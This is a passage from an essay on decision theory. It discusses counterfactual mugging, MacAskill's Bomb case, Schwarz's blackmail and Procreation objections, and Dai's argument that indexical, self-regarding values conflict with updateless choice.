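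Demski calls such cases "all-upside", because the agent gains by ignoring what she could have found out and has no odds to weigh. He calls counterfactual mugging "mixed-upside", because the agent who pays after tails only loses, while the gain goes to a possible self she no longer believes exists. How large that gain seems to her depends on her prior.

How Omega picks its statement also matters. Suppose it uses mathematical statements instead of a coin, asks for $100 when the statement is false, and would have paid $10,000 if it were true. A commenter on Demski's post points out that Omega might search only for complicated false statements. The agent should then refuse, even if she can't tell whether the statement is true, because nobody who accepts such offers receives the $10,000.

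The two types are not completely distinct. In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent who has already simulated the predictor and found the box empty gets nothing by taking only that box. Another commenter therefore argues that the gain goes to a different possible self in both types. The difference is that the agent facing Omega after tails exists whatever she does, whereas a different choice in Agent Simulates Predictor would have prevented the situation with the empty box. Demski agrees and adds that all-upside choices replace a worse situation with a better one, while mixed-upside choices are a gamble.

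A comment on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes a related difficulty formally. The agent can prove that taking one box would get it nothing, but it cannot prove that the predictor's reasoning is free of contradictions. The commenter grants that taking both boxes may be right here, but still finds the proof worrying.

According to the argument from consistency, the agent's way of choosing is at fault in both types of case, because both meet the argument's premises. Before the simulation, she would pay up to $999,000 to be kept from running it, and before the toss she would pay up to $4,950 for a contract with Omega. But someone can think it foolish to lose $999,000 by checking a forecast without thinking it foolish to keep $100 after tails. For that person, the first case is little reason to accept the argument's conclusion about the second.

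Demski thinks the two types may need different treatment, and mentions a theory that handles the all-upside cases but not the others. A commenter replies that an agent who can rewrite herself today should make herself pay in tomorrow's counterfactual mugging, so she must be fully updateless to be consistent. Demski answers that this kind of consistency may be incompatible with uncertainty about mathematics. If so, theorists would need a weaker form of consistency or another way to get what they wanted from it.

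### Paying when nobody planned ahead

The commenter's argument applies only to future games. In Nesov's original case, the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails, so she has had no chance to rewrite herself.

Defenders of paying often point out that a refuser would have missed $10,000 if the coin had landed heads. A critic can accept this but deny that it matters now. Defenders also say that the agent would have committed herself to paying if someone had told her about the offer before the coin toss. The critic answers that nobody did, and she made no commitment.

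Acting as if one had made a commitment also works differently here than in Newcomb's problem. Someone who takes one box as though she had long been committed to it is glad to find that the predictor treated her as committed, whereas someone who refuses to pay Omega after tails is glad that she never was. Defenders of taking one box often say that rational agents should win, but after tails, the agent who refuses seems to win, because she keeps her $100.

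Defenders reply that people study decision theory to guide choices they haven't yet faced. Anyone who considers Omega's game before the coin lands can see that payers do better on average, and so has a reason to prefer rules that tell her to pay. This is a good reason to adopt such a rule for future games, but the critic won't accept an average over both outcomes once the coin has landed.

An agent who can't decide which side is right might pay as a precaution. If she thinks the defenders are right with probability *r*, she might value paying at *r* × $4,950 − (1 − *r*) × $100, which is positive once *r* exceeds about 2%. This may be sensible advice for someone who meets Omega, but it doesn't settle which side is right, and it assumes that she can compare the two views' values in dollars.

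Refusal looks worse in a variant called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and also gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on the other face. An agent who pays on both faces gains $9,900 however the coin lands, and one who refuses on both gets nothing. Whichever face she sees, an updating agent who treats her response to the other face as fixed will refuse, since paying only costs her $100. She is then certain to do worse in the actual world, so she fails Demski's test for conflict with oneself. This argument doesn't apply to the original game, where an agent who sees tails never gets anything back.

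Accepting the loss seems less reasonable when the stakes are higher. Suppose that on tails Omega asks for the agent's hand, and that on heads it would have saved her life if she was someone who would give up her hand on tails. With a fair coin, the policy of giving up the hand is better whenever she values her life more than her hand. Many people who would hand over $100 would refuse to give up a hand, although the calculation has the same form. Perhaps they accepted the verdict about the $100 only because the loss was small.

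A defender of accepting the loss can appeal to reciprocity. Suppose a friend would have risked serious harm to save your life because she trusted you to do the same for her, and now you can save her life only by losing a hand. Many people would feel that they should make the sacrifice. But this sacrifice would save a real person, whereas nobody benefits from the agent's sacrifice after the coin lands tails. Someone who cares only about her own welfare would have no reason to make either sacrifice.

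### Bomb

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a case called Bomb, which combines severe stakes with an almost perfect predictor. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left box is free, but it may contain a bomb that would burn her slowly to death.

An agent must take one of two boxes, Left or Right. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to see which one she would take. It put a bomb in Left if it predicted that she would take Right, and nothing there if it predicted Left. Its error rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent sees the bomb in Left, beside a note explaining that the predictor expected her to take Right. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

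Suppose that the simulation also saw a bomb, and that she values her life at $10 million. If she would take Left on seeing a bomb, the predictor almost always leaves Left empty, and she takes it and pays nothing.

| On seeing a bomb in Left, take | Chance that she sees one | Loss if she does | Expected loss beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10⁻²⁴ | her life | $10⁻¹⁷ |
| Right | almost 100% | $100 | almost $100 |

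Taking Left is the better policy unless she values her life at more than about $10²⁶. An updateless agent with this prior therefore takes Left even when she sees the bomb, and MacAskill attributes the same choice to functional decision theory. Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100.

MacAskill finds taking Left worse than any strange advice that CDT or EDT gives. He adds a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest utility. Taking the bomb violates this principle, but so does paying Omega after tails. Defenders of updateless choice have already rejected the principle in that milder case, so the objection depends on how much worse taking the bomb seems.

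*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* discusses a similar principle, that one should not choose an act if one knows that an identifiable alternative would leave one better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for series of acts. Followers of CDT violate the extended principle in Newcomb Insurance, so a causal theorist who uses the principle to argue against taking Left needs a reason to apply it only to single acts.

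### Replies to Bomb

In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Dai points out that the case leaves open whether the predictor's simulation of the agent saw a bomb or an empty box. If it saw an empty box, it would have taken Left, which is free, so a real agent who sees a bomb must be facing one of the predictor's rare mistakes. Her response to a bomb would then have had no effect on the prediction, and an updateless agent would take Right like everyone else. The theories conflict only if the predictor simulated what she would do on seeing a bomb.

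Demski defends taking Left in that version. He compares the objection to a gambler's complaint about losing a bet that was still a good one, because the odds were a trillion trillion to one in her favour. He again judges a procedure by how well it does on average across the whole situation, and in Bomb, someone who would take Left almost never faces a bomb. If MacAskill's case had no predictor, and Left were simply deadly while Right cost $100, an updateless agent would take Right.

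The comparison with the gambler is imperfect because the gambler's money is already gone, while the agent looking at the bomb can still save her life for $100. Demski can answer that the predictor's forecast depended on what she would do at exactly this point, so she can't have the benefits of the Left policy while planning to drop it here. This explains why the policy is good, but it won't persuade a critic who judges her act by what she now knows.

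MacAskill also objects to judging by the prior. Suppose someone used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. He says that if she judges by her prior, she should still choose avocado. Demski replies that the best policy by her prior is to eat whichever sandwich she turns out to like, just as the umbrella owner's best policy depended on the sky.

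According to a further comment, an agent who sees the bomb is more likely to have wrong information about the predictor than to be witnessing a one-in-a-trillion-trillion error. This can change even an updateless agent's choice. Suppose her prior gives a probability *f* to a fraud who puts a bomb in Left whatever she would do. The policy of taking Left then has an expected loss of about *f* × $10 million, while taking Right still costs about $100. Taking Right is better once *f* exceeds one in 100,000, and few people would trust a stranger's note enough to put *f* lower than that. Our horror at taking Left may therefore come partly from doubts about the note, even if MacAskill insists that the agent has none.

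### Blackmail and existence

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects to the theory with a lower-stakes case. A blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 from someone whose secret would ruin her if it came out. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay, and his victim will never be in this position again. Under functional decision theory, Schwarz argues, she should refuse because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. He thinks she would be insane not to pay, since she can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

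The better policy depends on how often the blackmailer errs. Suppose ruin would cost her $1,000,000, and he targets payers and spares refusers, except that he errs with probability *e*. Refusing then has an expected loss of *e* × $1,000,000, and paying has an expected loss of (1 − *e*) × $1. Refusing is better only if he errs less than about once in a million cases. With a 1% error rate, refusers lose $10,000 on average and payers lose 99 cents, so an updateless agent would pay.

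Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. He also doubts that followers of functional decision theory do better in general. As with Greene's travellers, the comparison depends on which people we count. Among people who actually face a blackmailer, those who pay do far better.

In Schwarz's case Procreation, followers of functional decision theory do worse. A woman knows that having children would make her miserable. She believes that her father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory ruled out having children, she would probably not exist, and she would rather be miserable than not exist. Schwarz concludes that under the theory she should have children, although she already exists and could be happy without them.

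Consistency with her past gives her no reason to accept this advice. Her father made his choice before she existed, so she had no earlier self who could have wanted to bind her. An updateless agent whose prior dates from after her birth would stay childless. Only those who think an agent should choose from a standpoint before her creation have to accept Schwarz's verdict.

He suggests changing what an agent cares about instead of how it decides. Someone so proud that she would rather be ruined than submit will refuse to pay a blackmailer even under CDT, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone. To build an agent for a world like ours, he would keep CDT and make the agent care about others. It would still take both transparent boxes, but he thinks such offers practically never arise.

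### Caring about oneself in particular

Dai also attributes part of the disagreement to what agents value. In a comment on MacAskill's critique, he concedes that one version of the argument from Bomb works against updateless decision theory, at least for people. In this version, the simulation sees a bomb too, so the agent doesn't know whether she is the simulation or the real person.

Suppose she cares only about her own fate. If she is the simulation, she will stop existing as soon as she chooses, so neither box is better for her. If she is real, taking Left will burn her. She therefore prefers Right, but updateless decision theory can't represent this preference, because its utility function assigns values to complete histories of the world. A history includes what happens to the simulation and to the real person without marking either as "me". Preferences that depend on which person one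 is are called indexical, and Dai says that updateless theories in effect force an agent to be altruistic towards her copies.

An example without chance or deception shows how indexical values can cause inconsistency. Tonight a machine will copy Ann. One of the resulting people will wake in a red room and the other in a blue one. The person in the red room can give up $100 so that the other receives $10,000. Tonight, Ann has equal reason to care about both, so she wants the person in the red room to pay. In the morning, that person wants money for herself and refuses. She has learned which of the two she is, but nothing about what happens in the world, since Ann already knew that someone would wake in each room.

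Ann could describe her goal as "money for me" both at night and in the morning. But "me" refers to different people at those two times, so her ranking of histories changes overnight. In this respect she is like a hyperbolic discounter, whose preference reverses as a reward gets closer.

Self-regard doesn't cause this trouble in ordinary life. The umbrella owner can be entirely selfish and still carry out her plan, because nobody copies her. When Ann is copied, she can stay consistent only if she keeps valuing both people as she did the night before. She needn't value them equally, but how much she values each must not depend on which one she turns out to be. She would then no longer be self-regarding in Dai's sense. Alternatively, she could foresee that she would refuse to pay and leave paying out of her plans, as a sophisticated agent would.

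The argument from consistency assumed that the agent's tastes stay the same. If we judge tastes by how she ranks histories, Ann's tastes change overnight, and the argument doesn't apply to her. A commenter replied to Dai that even a selfish person in Bomb would want to commit, before opening her eyes, to taking Left. Dai agreed, but said she had made no such commitment. Given her values, choosing Right is then rational, and he didn't know how to argue otherwise without showing that her values are wrong. He thinks the problem matters less for AI systems because he doesn't think it makes sense to give them indexical values.

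### A clash of values or of rationality?

Dai's diagnosis doesn't explain every refusal. Someone whose predictor runs no simulation, like Parfit's traveller, needn't wonder whether she is a copy. (One reply in the same thread is that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person would itself be conscious.)

Unselfish people can also refuse Omega. Suppose an agent wants only to help a charity. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks for $100 of the charity's money. Omega would have given the charity $10,000 if the coin had landed heads. The agent's values single out no particular person, but if she updates on tails, paying still only harms the charity. She and an updateless donor want the same thing but disagree about which probabilities to use, so their disagreement seems to be about rationality.

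Demski suggests that an agent who refuses may care only about the real world, so one could still call her refusal a difference in values. "The real world" would then be another indexical term, like "me" for the person in the red room. But on this reading, every updating agent's values change whenever she rules something out. No updating agent would then have the stable tastes that the argument from consistency requires, so the argument would not apply to any of them. Its defenders would have to say that caring only about the real world is itself a mistake, which doesn't follow from a demand for consistency.

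*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* also takes these cases out of decision theory. It describes the motive for choices like taking Left as something like "cooperating with your past self", and holds that this gives the same recommendations while being much less counterintuitive. But if the motive is concern for one's past self, someone could care enough to give Omega $100 but not enough to burn to death.
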